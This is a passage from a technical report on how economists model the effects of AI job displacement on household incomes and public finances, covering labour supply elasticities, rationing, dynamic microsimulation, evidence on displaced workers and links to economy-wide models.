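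Economists estimate the real weights by finding the values that make the choices observed in a survey most likely, and they let the weights vary with age, education and children. They usually add a fixed cost of working because, as de Boer notes, the model otherwise predicts too many people in jobs of a few hours a week.

Two people with the same wage and family often make different choices, so modellers add a random term to the value of each option. For each household, the modeller draws sets of random terms and keeps only those that make its actual choice the best option, such as full-time work for someone who works full time. Bargain and colleagues used 100 such sets per household. The modeller then changes the tax and benefit rules, keeps the random terms fixed and finds the best option under each set. After the benefit rise in the invented country, a person who had been working full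 time would switch to fewer hours or none in about 17 of every 100 sets. The household's response is the average over all the sets.

Figari and colleagues note that economists usually leave disabled people, students, early retirees and the self-employed out of labour supply models, then assume that these groups do not respond at all. Early retirement and self-employment are both plausible responses to losing an office job to AI.

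### Borrowing an elasticity

Estimating a discrete choice model requires detailed data and considerable econometric skill, so some analysts instead borrow an elasticity from earlier research and apply it to the changes in incentives that a static model calculates. The participation elasticity is the percentage change in employment when the financial gain from working rises by 1 per cent.

If a new means-tested transfer raises the participation tax rate from 40 to 55 per cent, someone who takes a job keeps 45 cents of each euro earned instead of 60. With an elasticity of 0.25, the change in log employment is 0.25 × ln(0.45/0.60) = −0.072, a fall in employment of about 7 per cent. The fall is about 3 per cent with an elasticity of 0.1 and about 8 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3.

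Ollonqvist and colleagues did this for the whole Finnish workforce. They first predicted each person's full-time pay from characteristics such as age, education, region and work history, because people without jobs have no observed wage. They then used SISU, Finland's national tax-benefit model, to calculate each household's income with that person in and out of work, under the old and new rules. The new rules raised the average participation tax rate from 66.0 to 66.5 per cent, which cut the gain from working by about 1.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.2, this implied a 0.3 per cent fall in employment, or 5,700 fewer person-years of work. To work out who was affected, they lengthened the unemployment spells already in the data, with bigger changes for people whose incentives had weakened most, and recalculated taxes and benefits.

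A second calculation covers people who keep working but earn less. It uses the effective marginal tax rate, the share of a small pay rise that a household loses to taxes and withdrawn benefits. To measure this rate, the economists added 1,200 euros to each worker's annual earnings. They then applied an elasticity of taxable income, again 0.2, which gave a fall in gross earnings of 140 million euros. This elasticity reflects tax planning as well as changes in hours worked. For example, when the United Kingdom announced in 2009 that its top tax rate would rise the following year, high earners brought income forward, and according to Figari and colleagues revenue jumped in the first year and dropped in the second.

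The result depends heavily on the elasticity chosen. One survey of 35 papers, cited by Ollonqvist and colleagues, gives a preferred participation elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2, while another gives 0.25. A Finnish study of mothers with small children found 0.8. With that elasticity, the 7 per cent fall in the example would be about 21 per cent. Even well-known results are disputed. Several studies found that an American tax credit for low earners brought many people into work after its 1993 expansion, but Kleven attributes most of that rise to other changes at the time.

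For large reforms, the formula matters as well as the elasticity. Ollonqvist and colleagues multiply the elasticity by the proportional change in the gain from work, where the example above used a logarithm. The two are almost the same for small changes. Both columns here start from a participation tax rate of 40 per cent and use an elasticity of 0.25:

| New participation tax rate | Fall in employment, proportional formula | Fall in employment, logarithmic formula |
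|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6% | 7% |
| 70% | 13% | 16% |
| 85% | 19% | 29% |
| 100% | 25% | 100% |

When work brings no financial gain, three-quarters of workers keep their jobs under the first formula and none do under the second. Past reforms rarely change incentives that much, so they offer little help in choosing between the two. Ollonqvist and colleagues recommend their method for ordinary yearly changes and say that larger reforms need more structure, such as an explicit description of people's preferences.

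A participation elasticity can also miss people's response to a basic income. In the invented country, giving everyone 10,000 euros leaves the gain from full-time work at 19,000 euros and the participation tax rate at 52.5 per cent, so the elasticity predicts no response unless taxes rise to fund the payment. In the discrete choice model, the share of people not working rises from 17.6 to 26.8 per cent because the extra income makes a wage less valuable, which economists call an income effect. Ollonqvist and colleagues assume this effect is zero, which is reasonable for a benefit rise of 20 euros a month but hard to defend for a payment large enough to live on.

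This method is also hard to apply to several reforms at once. In *A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland*, Tanskanen (2025) points out that each elasticity describes one pathway for one group of people. Analysts need one elasticity for the level of unemployment benefit and another for how long it lasts, and adding the two effects may count the same people twice. Tanskanen instead simulates people who weigh future wages, benefits and pensions each time they decide whether to work. He expects such a model to show larger responses because it includes more pathways. These differences would matter after a large AI shock, when a government might change the level, duration and conditions of benefits together.

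### When there is no job to choose

The main objection to modelling labour supply is that people can only choose a job if an employer offers one. In a standard discrete choice model, a clerk whose occupation has just lost half its jobs can still pick 40 hours a week at the old wage. If no employer will hire the clerk, zero hours is the only option left and has a probability of 1. The clerk's disposable income is then 12,000 euros, the same as in the static simulation. Figari and colleagues accept ignoring labour supply responses when people's choices are constrained, as in times of high unemployment.

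Treating people who cannot find work as though they prefer not to work also distorts estimates of labour supply. The model overstates how much they value free time, which makes them seem less responsive than they are. But it also lets all of them take a job as soon as wages rise, which makes them seem more responsive. Bargain and colleagues found that the second error was larger for most groups.

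Their solution was to add the risk of not finding a job, which economists call rationing. They counted people as involuntarily unemployed if they had looked for work in the past four weeks and could start within two. They then estimated how the risk varied with education, region and past employment. In a model of this type, if *Φ* is a person's risk of finding no job and *P_0* is the probability of preferring not to work, there are three outcomes:

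- not working by choice: *P_0*
- wanting a job but having none: *Φ × (1 − P_0)*
- working the hours in option *k*: *(1 − Φ) × P_k*

In the invented country, the higher benefit cut the share of people in work by 5.3 percentage points when anyone who wanted a job could find one, and by 3.7 points when 30 per cent of those who wanted a job could not.

The next table shows the percentage change in labour supply when wages rise by 1 per cent, with and without rationing. De Boer reports the German results of Bargain and colleagues next to his own for the Netherlands:

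| Group | Involuntarily unemployed | Response without rationing | Response with rationing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, single men | 10% | 0.300 | 0.152 |
| Germany, single women | 11% | 0.267 | 0.104 |
| Germany, men in couples | 6% | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| Germany, women in couples | 6% | 0.351 | 0.316 |
| Netherlands, single parents | 8% | 0.181 | 0.148 |
| Netherlands, women in couples with children | 4% | 0.314 | 0.283 |
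| Netherlands, men in couples with children | 1% | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| Netherlands, singles without children | 5% | 0.043 | 0.049 |

Allowing for rationing halves the estimated labour supply response of single people in Germany but barely changes that of most Dutch groups. De Boer attributes the difference mainly to low unemployment in the Netherlands between 2006 and 2009, when only 4.5 per cent of his sample wanted work and had none. He found larger corrections for people with little education and for non-Western immigrants, who were more likely to be looking for a job.

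The size of the correction for rationing also depends on whom a policy attracts. If Bargain and colleagues had ignored rationing, they would have overstated the employment effect of the German bonus by about 60 per cent. For the mini-job reform the difference was not statistically significant, because most of the people it drew into work were women in couples who had not been looking for a job. A wage subsidy for workers displaced by AI would resemble the bonus, since many of those workers would already be looking for jobs.

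Nobody has estimated these models for an economy in which a fifth or more of the workforce cannot find a job. If the pattern in the table continued, ignoring rationing would distort the results far more than it did in Germany. The estimated risks of unemployment would also be highest for the wrong people. In de Boer's data, 11 per cent of single parents with little education were involuntarily unemployed, compared with 3 per cent of highly educated single parents. In the Irish simulation of AI, however, office professionals lose jobs at a much higher rate than building workers. A modeller could include the shock in the labour supply model by adding the Irish loss rates to each occupation's value of *Φ*, but the job losses would still be an assumption.

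De Boer's paper also allows for people who give up looking. In this version, people search for work only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort, and the benefit depends on their chance of getting an offer. For single parents, the response to a 1 per cent wage rise falls slightly further, from 0.148 to 0.136. If AI made offers scarce, the same mechanism could lead some people to stop searching. Official unemployment figures, which count only people looking for work, would then understate the loss of jobs.

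Other economists build the scarcity of jobs into the options that people choose from. In an approach that Aaberge and co-authors introduced in 1995, each option is a job with its own wage and hours, and some types of job are harder for some people to find. Green and Sonnewald used a model of this kind for Belgium. Compared with a model that gives each person one fixed wage, it can better represent the low-paid offers that displaced workers might receive, but the offers still reflect the labour market that produced the data.

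### Adding employers' demand

Rationing models treat the risk of finding no job as a fixed feature of each person. Bargain and colleagues assume that anyone who could not find work before a reform still cannot find it afterwards, and that employers do not change the wages they offer. But if a reform sends many more people looking for jobs, wages may have to fall for employers to hire them all.

Peichl and Siegloch (2010), in *Accounting for labor demand effects in structural labor supply models*, combined a labour supply model with information on how many workers firms hire at different wages. They tested the combined model on a proposal for "workfare" in Germany, under which people have to work in return for benefits. Employers' reactions offset about 25 per cent of the increase in labour supply.

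An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reform makes 10 per cent more people willing to work at the present wage. For each 1 per cent fall in wages, employers hire 0.75 per cent more workers and 0.25 per cent of workers withdraw. Wages then fall by 10 per cent and employment rises by 7.5 per cent. The other 2.5 per cent withdraw because of the lower wage, which removes a quarter of the extra labour supply.

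The result depends on employers wanting the same number of workers as before at any given wage. That is a fair assumption when the government changes a benefit, but an AI shock would directly change how many workers employers want, since firms that can automate a task may not hire people to do it even at much lower pay. Peichl and Siegloch's method could include such a change only if someone estimated it separately, and estimating the effect on wages throughout the economy would require a wider model.

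### Policy after the shock

Labour supply models are therefore better suited to questions about policy than to predicting the shock, which the modeller has to specify. They can estimate how people would respond if AI reduced pay but left jobs available, as in the example where hourly wages halve.

With that in place, a labour supply model can compare a basic income with a wage subsidy or a higher unemployment benefit in a way that a static model cannot. The ranking of the policies may depend on how many jobs are left. In the invented country, raising the unemployment benefit lowers the employment rate by 5.3 percentage points with no rationing and by 2.7 points when half of those who want work cannot find it. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because an unemployed person may take a job that someone else gives up for the higher benefit, so total employment need not fall.

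A wage subsidy encourages people to accept low-paid jobs, but it does nothing for those who receive no offers unless employers respond by creating jobs. After a shock that removes many jobs, a ministry using a standard labour supply model would therefore tend to overstate how much a generous benefit reduces employment and how much a wage subsidy raises it.

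## The case for dynamic microsimulation

A household's financial loss when someone loses a job depends largely on what happens over the following years. A clerk who finds similar work within three months loses at most three months' pay, while one who stays out of work for two years uses up any insurance benefit, may have to accept lower pay and will probably retire on a smaller pension. A one-year snapshot treats the two clerks alike. Dynamic microsimulation follows each simulated person from year to year, so a modeller can estimate how long each person stays out of work instead of assuming, as the Irish study does, that everyone who loses a job is out of work for more than nine months.

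The effect on pensions alone can be large. Suppose the invented country pays a yearly pension worth 1.5 per cent of the earnings from each year of work. A 50-year-old who earns 40,000 euros a year until retiring at 67 adds 10,200 euros to the yearly pension. If the same worker instead loses the job at 50, spends two years unemployed and then earns 30,000 euros a year, those 17 years add only 6,750 euros. The lower pension does not reduce the household's income until 17 years after the shock.

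### How long people stay out of work

If a jobless person has the same chance *f* of finding work every month, the probability of still being jobless after *n* months is *(1 − f)^n*. After nine months, about 8 per cent of people are still jobless if the monthly chance is 25 per cent, and about 63 per cent if it is 5 per cent. A static study that assumes no re-employment sets *f* to zero.

The table covers a worker in the invented country who loses a job paying 40,000 euros, eventually finds one paying 30,000 and keeps it. The losses are averages over the first five years, calculated on the assumption that the state applies its tax and benefit rules month by month.

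| Monthly chance of finding work | Still jobless after nine months | Average months jobless in five years | Household's loss (euros) | State's loss (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 4 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| 5% | 63% | 19 | 54,000 | 44,000 |
| 0% | 100% | 60 | 95,000 | 105,000 |

When work is easy to find, more than four-fifths of the household's loss comes from lower pay after the return to work. The state loses five times as much in the bottom row as in the top row, although the same person has lost the same job in both.

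Unemployment also depends on the chance of finding work. If a share *s* of workers lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find work, the unemployment rate settles at *s / (s + f)*, ignoring people who leave the labour force. With *s* at 1.25 per cent and *f* at 25 per cent, it settles at about 5 per cent. It would reach 20 per cent if *s* rose fivefold, or if *s* stayed the same and *f* fell to 5 per cent.

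These two economies have the same unemployment rate, but their unemployed need very different things from the state. About 8 per cent of the unemployed have been out of work for at least nine months where job losses have risen, compared with 63 per cent where hiring has slowed. Many of that 63 per cent will have no insurance benefit left. A ministry that has only a forecast of 20 per cent unemployment therefore cannot tell what the unemployed will be entitled to. Early reports that AI is changing recruitment make the slow-hiring case worth simulating.

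Orcutt's argument for simulating individuals also applies to time out of work, because an average job-finding rate understates how many people stay jobless. If half of displaced workers have a 25 per cent chance of finding work each month and the other half have a 5 per cent chance, 35 per cent are still jobless after nine months. Giving everyone the average chance of 15 per cent would put the figure at 23 per cent.

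### One simulated year

A dynamic model usually starts from the same kind of sample as a static one and updates it once a year. Everyone ages a year, and some people die, have children, leave their parents' home, marry or separate. The model then determines who loses a job, who finds one and what each worker earns, and calculates taxes and benefits. Because the simulation has produced a work history for each person, the modeller does not have to guess which benefits a newly jobless person can claim, as users of SWITCH must.

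The order of the steps matters because each one uses the results of those before it. *Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (2025) examines MikroSim, a German model that runs 14 such steps on an artificial population of more than 80 million people.

Each event has a probability, which economists estimate from surveys or official records that cover many years. For an event that either happens or does not, they often use a logit equation:

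*p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·x)))*

Here *x* is the person's characteristics, *b* is the weight on each, and *a*, the intercept, sets the general level of risk. The characteristics often include whether the person worked last year, because people who did are more likely to work this year. Without that term, simulated people would move in and out of jobs far too often, and almost nobody would be out of work for long.

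A random number then determines what happens to each person. *Projecting Labor Force Participation and Earnings in CBO's Long-Term Microsimulation Model* (Harris, Sabelhaus and Schwabish, 2006) gives the example of someone with a 60 per cent chance of entering the labour market. The computer draws a number between 0 and 100, and the person enters if it is below 60. In a large sample, about 60 per cent of such people will enter, but each person's simulated career is only one of many possible ones.

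### Three working models

*The Italian Treasury Dynamic Microsimulation Model* documents T-DYMM, which the Italian finance ministry uses to project the incomes of 238,431 sample members from 2015 to 2070. Their career histories come from survey answers linked to social insurance records. For each simulated year, one equation determines who works, another assigns workers to one of five categories, such as permanent employee or self-employed, and further steps set months worked and pay. *The Treasury Dynamic Microsimulation Model (T-DYMM)* (Conti, 2023) describes using the model to test wider unemployment insurance and a guaranteed pension, both of which depend on people's past work.

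T-DYMM suits slow changes better than sudden ones. In the model, permanent employees work either the whole year or none of it, so a four-month gap between two permanent jobs, the average in the top row of the table, would not appear in its results.

CBO's long-term model, CBOLT, covers about 300,000 people, drawn from Social Security records that begin in 1951. According to *CBO's Long-Term Model* (Meyerson, Pineles-Mark and colleagues, 2009), it projects more than 75 years ahead and takes its labour market probabilities from 30 years of survey data. Schwabish and Topoleski describe two kinds of shock that it applies to individual pay. A permanent shock moves a worker's earnings above or below those of similar people for good, as a promotion might, and a transitory shock, such as a bonus or an illness, lasts one year. A modeller could use both to represent displacement, as a bad year followed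 by a lasting cut in pay.

SimPaths, an open-source model led by researchers at the universities of Essex and Glasgow, is the closest of the three to the labour supply models of the previous section. Each year in the British version, a single adult chooses among five options for weekly hours, and a couple among 25. The program assigns each household the taxes and benefits that a static British model calculated for a similar household. SimPaths has no employers, so it treats everyone who wants to work as working. Its developers adjust people's estimated preferences until the simulated employment rate matches the observed one. If a modeller used this adjustment to represent an AI shock, the simulation would treat mass unemployment as a sudden increase in people's preference for leisure.

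A more basic obstacle is that neither the equations that Harris and colleagues list for CBOLT nor those in SimPaths include a person's occupation. Both sets predict work from much the same information, such as age, sex, education and family. A modeller therefore cannot simply add an AI exposure score, and would first have to assign occupations to the simulated people and estimate how they move between them.

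### People who plan ahead

Life-cycle models replace many of the estimated probabilities with decisions. In Tanskanen's Finnish model, simulated adults reconsider their work, hours and retirement every three months, giving less weight to later years. Layoffs, illness and births still happen by chance. The model has 16 employment states, including three types of unemployment. People who resign face a penalty that people who are laid off do not.

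Solving such a model is hard because the best choice today depends on every situation that might follow. An earlier version that described people with 13 variables had about 10^21 combinations, and the new one has 67 variables for each pair of adults. Tanskanen therefore uses reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program finds good decisions by trial and error.

The advantage for studying AI is that simulated people can react to changes that have no precedent in the data. If a 61-year-old accountant's chance of finding another job fell sharply, the simulated accountant might retire as early as the rules allowed. An equation estimated on past retirements would predict this only if earlier accountants had faced something similar.

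But the Finnish model leaves out saving, so its displaced workers cannot live on savings while looking for a better job. Its simulated people also learn the odds they face over very many simulated lives. Real workers would have to guess whether a job in their occupation will exist in five years, and some would guess badly. One version of SimPaths includes saving, but it also assumes that people correctly anticipate the risks in the model.

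### What happened to displaced workers in the past

To replace the zero earnings that a static study assigns to displaced workers, a modeller needs to know how soon they find jobs and what those jobs pay. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) set the pattern for later research. It uses quarterly earnings records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986 to compare people with at least six years at a firm who left while it was cutting a large part of its workforce with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left, and six years afterwards were still about 25 per cent below what the comparison implied.

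Comparing displaced workers with people who never lost a job probably exaggerates the loss a little, since some of the displaced would have had setbacks anyway. Later studies with other designs still find large and lasting losses. Davis and von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), used American Social Security records for men who had spent at least three years at a larger firm. Over 20 years, men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost earnings with a present value of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

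That result matters for a large AI shock because pay losses estimated in an ordinary year would probably be too low for an economy with 20 per cent unemployment. Neither the United States nor Germany has had a modern episode of that size that could be used to correct the estimate.

Researchers disagree about why displaced workers' pay stays low. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) found in German records that most of the lasting fall in wages came from moving to lower-paying employers. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) found that lower-paying employers explained only 17 per cent of the loss among workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession, while more than half came from losing a job that had suited the worker well. If the German explanation holds for AI, displaced workers would recover much of their pay once high-paying firms started hiring again, but if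 the American one holds, most of the loss would remain.

All these estimates describe people who lost their jobs abruptly, often at struggling firms. AI might instead shrink an occupation over a decade, as employers stop replacing those who leave. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) followed Swedish workers whose occupations later shrank. Their total earnings from 1986 to 2013 were only 2 to 5 per cent lower than those of similar workers in other occupations, although the lowest paid in each occupation lost up to 8 to 11 per cent. Most people had time to move, so the speed of the shock may matter as much as its size, and a single-year simulation cannot represent speed.

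### The slow recovery after the China shock

Trade is the best-known case of a large shock concentrated in particular places. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and measured how far each depended on industries that faced growing Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. They used Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand. For each extra 1,000 dollars of imports per worker over a decade, the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Annual wage income fell by about 550 dollars per adult, while government transfers rose by only 58 dollars per head.

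*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the same three economists, found that employment rates and income per head in the exposed areas were still lower in 2019, although the growth in import competition had levelled off by 2010. Few people had moved away, and most of the lost manufacturing jobs had translated into a lower overall employment rate.

*Places versus People* (2025) uses records that follow individual workers. The number of jobs in exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, but mainly because young adults and immigrants took jobs in services. Former factory workers mostly stayed in these areas and never made up their lost earnings. A model that tracked only local employment would have shown a recovery and missed these workers' lasting losses.

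Feigenbaum and Gross found a similar split in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), which concerns the mechanisation of American telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940. A decade after a city's exchange was mechanised, its former operators were more likely to have stopped working or to be in a lower-paid occupation. Young women who reached working age after the change found other jobs, and their employment rate did not fall.

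### Workers leaving AI-exposed jobs

Evidence on AI itself covers a much shorter period. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs, and pay had changed little. The payroll data do not show where the young people who would otherwise have held these jobs went, and a dynamic model needs that information.

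*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) links 1.6 million spells in American job training programmes, from 2012 to 2023, to measures of AI exposure and compares trainees with similar people who received only help with job search. Training raised the earnings of people from highly exposed occupations, but by 25 per cent less than for people from less exposed ones. Those who trained for AI-intensive work gained less than those who chose more general training. Nearly all of these people lost their previous jobs before generative AI spread and for reasons unrelated to it, so the results show how much training helps exposed workers in a fairly healthy labour market.

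A modeller could plausibly assume that pay after re-employment is anywhere from a few per cent lower, as in slowly declining Swedish occupations, to 25 per cent lower, as in Pennsylvania. The evidence that these losses grow with unemployment is strong enough to justify linking the two in a simulation.

### Matching an outside forecast

Critics correctly point out that most models in use take their transition rates from ordinary years, and often take the total number of people in work from an outside forecast.

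The second results from alignment, in which modellers adjust individual probabilities until the simulated total matches an outside figure. One common method adds the same number to the intercept *a* of everyone's logit equation, adjusting that number until the average probability hits the target. This multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

Suppose three workers have estimated risks of losing their jobs this year of 2, 5 and 20 per cent, an average of 9 per cent. The table compares this method with simply multiplying each risk by the same number:

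| Estimated risk | Target 18%, risks multiplied | Target 18%, intercept shifted | Target 50%, risks multiplied | Target 50%, intercept shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% | 11% | 28% | 46% |
| 20% | 40% | 38% | 111% | 80% |

The choice between multiplying the risks and shifting the intercept hardly matters for the smaller shock. For the larger one, multiplying gives an impossible figure, much as the Irish allocation formula does when 40 per cent of jobs disappear. Shifting the intercept keeps every risk below 100 per cent, but it raises the safest worker's risk 12-fold and the most vulnerable worker's only fourfold. That pattern comes from the shape of the logit curve, not from evidence about AI.

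T-DYMM takes its target employment rates by age and sex from the assumptions behind the European Commission's 2021 Ageing Report. If those assumptions include no AI shock, the simulation won't either, whatever its individual equations imply. The developers defend this choice of target by arguing that an official model should agree with official forecasts and concentrate on how income is distributed.

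*Alignment*, a page by researchers at Essex, is more critical. It says the method assumes that a model predicts totals poorly but differences between people well, and calls this assumption "very dangerous and unwarranted". The model's predictions of differences between people are especially doubtful in an AI shock, because probabilities estimated on past data, like the unemployment risks in de Boer's model, would assign most job losses to less educated people rather than office workers.

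Alignment can also cancel the losses it is supposed to distribute. CBOLT scales individual earnings to match a total from its macroeconomic component. Suppose the invented country has 100 workers on 40,000 euros, and ten of them move to jobs paying 30,000. If the forecast total stays at 4 million euros, scaling raises everyone's pay by 2.6 per cent. The other 90 workers get a pay rise only because the forecast did not include the displacement.

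### Varying the rates openly

Supporters reply that a modeller can choose the targets and publish them. *The Italian Treasury Dynamic Microsimulation Model* mentions alignment as a way to run alternative scenarios. *The Structure and Incentives of a COVID related Emergency Wage Subsidy* (2021) similarly matched a simulated workforce to pandemic employment figures by age, sex, industry and occupation, then compared subsidy designs under those conditions. This method separates the shock from the policy, as the static approach does, and an AI study could set its targets by occupation in the same way.

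MIDAS, the pension model of Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau, has to agree with the bureau's other projections. *Dynamic microsimulation of income inequality and poverty risk for government* (van den Bosch, 2024) describes this as both a constraint and a support. Van den Bosch worries that projections of poverty could be largely an artefact of the model. One response is to vary an assumption and show the result, for example by letting wages grow by 1 per cent a year from 2040 instead of 1.5 per cent. Another is to check that the model does not spread jobs too evenly across households, because that would understate poverty.

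For an AI shock, the equivalent would be a grid for each assumed number of lost jobs, with monthly job-finding chances of 25, 15 and 5 per cent along one side and pay losses of 5, 15 and 25 per cent along the other. Readers could see which assumption affects the cost most. This would answer the criticism that alignment hides the forecast, but it would not show which cell of the grid is likely. The results would be conditional projections, as in the static approach, but they would depend on more assumptions and cover many more years.

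A harder difficulty is that modellers cannot freely choose the chance of finding work. If employers offer 10,000 suitable jobs a month and 40,000 people are looking, the average chance is at most 25 per cent. If 200,000 are looking, it is at most 5 per cent, and a model that still used 25 per cent would put 50,000 people a month into 10,000 jobs. The chance depends on how many others have been displaced and how many workers employers want at the going wage, which none of these household models determines. Richiardi (2020), in *(towards) A Tax-benefit Agent-Based Model*, argues that feedback from the wider economy becomes a concern when trends are strong, and a very large AI shock would be such a case.

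## The case for linking households to a model of the whole economy

Wages and profits come out of the same output, so a modeller who chooses a number of lost jobs, a pay rise and a higher return on capital has also chosen a figure for output, often without noticing. The Irish study combines a 7 per cent loss of jobs, a pay rise of 2.6 per cent and a rise of about 40 per cent in households' interest and dividends. In an economy that produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital, the job losses and pay rises would reduce total pay to 60 × 0.93 × 1.026, or 57.3. If all capital income rose by 40 per cent, it would come to 56 and output would have to reach 113. Each remaining worker would have to produce 22 per cent more than before. If the study had started from a higher return on savings, interest and dividends would have risen by 10 per cent, and applying that rise to all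 capital income would require output to grow by only about 1 per cent.

The Irish figures do not have to add up in exactly this way, because households' interest and dividends are only part of capital income. But a static model does not check whether they could add up in any economy. Supporters of economy-wide models would take all of these figures from one such model and use a household model to work out who gains and who loses. The economy-wide model would also determine how many jobs employers offer when many people are looking for work, which dynamic microsimulation leaves open.

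### What has to add up

If firms compete with each other, wages and payments to capital use up the whole of output:

*Y = wL + rK*

Here *w* is the wage, *L* the number of workers, *K* the stock of capital and *r* the rental price, the cost of using a unit of capital for a year. When workers receive 60 per cent of income, a gain in productivity has to show up in these two prices roughly as follows:

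*productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × (% change in w) + 0.4 × (% change in r)*

If AI raises productivity by 3 per cent, wages could rise by 5 per cent while the rental price of capital stays the same. They could also rise by 1 per cent while the rental price rises by 6 per cent, or fall by 1 per cent while it rises by 9 per cent. Once a modeller has fixed the productivity gain and the return on capital, those two figures determine the wage.

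Economists use two main kinds of model to predict which combination would occur. A CGE model starts from a table of one year's payments between industries, households and the government. The modeller adds equations for how firms choose between workers and machines and how households spend their income, then solves for wages and prices. Task-based models, which are usually smaller, divide production into tasks that either workers or capital can perform, and represent automation as a shift of tasks from workers to capital.

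Neither kind usually contains many households. A typical CGE model has fewer than ten household groups, such as farm workers or urban professionals, and assumes that income differences within each group never change. Bourguignon, Robilliard and Robinson (2003) objected to this assumption in *Representative versus real households in the macro-economic modeling of inequality*. Household surveys generally show that changes in inequality within such groups matter at least as much as changes between them. In the invented country, a fall of 10 per cent in the total pay of clerks would leave a representative clerk with 28,200 euros to spend instead of 31,000. If the fall came from one clerk in ten losing a job, that clerk would have 12,000 euros, but the model would contain nobody that poor.

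### Passing results down, up and back again

Bourguignon and his co-authors proposed using the real households from a survey instead. In the method they developed, now known as the top-down link, the modeller works through these steps:

1. Run the economy-wide model with and without the shock, and record the change in wages and employment for each type of worker, in prices and in the return on capital.
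2. Multiply the pay of each worker in the survey by the wage change for that type of worker.
3. Use alignment to change who has a job, until the number of people in work changes by the same percentage as in the economy-wide model.
4. Give anyone who gains a job a wage predicted from age, education and similar characteristics.
5. Adjust each household's capital income, and correct its spending power for price changes using its own mix of purchases.
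6. Apply the tax and benefit rules.

The alignment target now comes from a model that includes the shock, which an official forecast may leave out. Bourguignon and colleagues applied the approach to Indonesia, simulating a change in foreign savings before the Asian financial crisis and comparing the results with those of a standard model with representative households.

The two models are consistent when average pay, employment, prices and capital income change by the same percentages in both. Modellers match changes rather than levels because the levels rarely agree. For example, economists measure the labour share in several ways. The Anthropic scenarios discussed below start from a labour share of 60 per cent, while Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports a record low of 53 per cent for the United States in the second quarter of 2026. The two models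 must also cover the same people and period. If an economy-wide model describes the world after every adjustment is complete, its wages should not be used in a household model of the first year after a layoff.

A top-down link ignores how households react. If wages fall, some people will work less, which makes workers scarcer and pushes wages back up. In a bottom-up link, the modeller adds up the responses from a labour supply model and passes the total to the economy-wide model. An iterative link alternates between top-down and bottom-up until the results stop changing.

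Suppose AI would cut wages by 10 per cent if everyone went on working as much as before. As in the earlier workfare example, each 1 per cent fall in wages leads employers to hire 0.75 per cent more workers and leads 0.25 per cent of workers to leave the labour market.

| Round | Wage change from the economy-wide model | Labour supply change from the household model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.0% | −2.5% |
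| 2 | −6.7% | −1.7% |
| 3 | −7.8% | −1.9% |
| 4 | −7.4% | −1.9% |
| Final result | −7.5% | −1.9% |

A modeller who stopped after the first wage figure, as in a top-down link, would overstate the fall in wages by a third. But the rounds do not always settle. If 0.9 per cent of workers withdrew for each 1 per cent fall in wages, the wage change would go from −10 per cent to +2 and then to −12.4, with the swings growing each round. A fall of about 4.5 per cent would balance the market. A modeller can usually fix this by moving the wage only part of the way towards the new figure in each round.

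Some economists avoid the exchange by putting every surveyed household inside the CGE model. They then have to adjust the survey or the national accounts until the totals agree, and standard CGE software poorly handles yes-or-no choices such as whether to take a job.

The choice between these methods can change the results. Colombo, in *Linking CGE and Microsimulation Models*, used all three to simulate the same reform in the same fictitious economy and got different results, especially for poverty and the distribution of income. The later journal version stresses that the differences depend on how well the survey data agree with the economy-wide data and on exactly how the modeller passes feedback between the models.

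Static modellers can raise unemployment by reweighting the survey. *Sequential linking of Computable General Equilibrium and microsimulation models* compares this technique with the behavioural method of Bourguignon and his co-authors. Reweighting is simpler because it needs no equation for who works, and it may be good enough for a rise in unemployment of one or two percentage points. But in the most extreme of the Anthropic scenarios, unemployment among people from office and professional jobs rises from 2.9 to 17.9 per cent, so a modeller would have to multiply the weights of the few unemployed people from those jobs in the survey by about six.

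### British households in a task-based model

Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) have come closest to joining household data with a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, in an International Monetary Fund study called *AI Adoption and Inequality*. They used data on 28,588 employees in 14,780 households from the British Wealth and Assets Survey between 2016 and 2020. They ranked occupations by the same AI exposure index as the Irish study and counted the highest-ranked ones, covering up to 30 per cent of all hours worked, as exposed. About 60 per cent of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in exposed occupations, compared with 15 per cent at the 10th. High earners also had the most wealth and kept more of it in assets such as shares.

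In their task-based model, each percentile of the income distribution is a separate kind of worker, *z*, whose pay is:

*w_z = (1 − α_z) × η_z × Y / l_z*

Here *α_z* is the share of the group's tasks that capital performs, *η_z* is the weight of the group's work in total output, and *l_z* is its number of workers. AI raises *α_z* for exposed groups, which pushes their pay down, and raises total output, *Y*, which pushes everyone's pay up. If output grows by 10.6 per cent, a group whose *α_z* rises from 40 to 50 per cent has its pay fall by about 8 per cent, since (0.5/0.6) × 1.106 = 0.92. A group whose *α_z* does not change gets the full 10.6 per cent.

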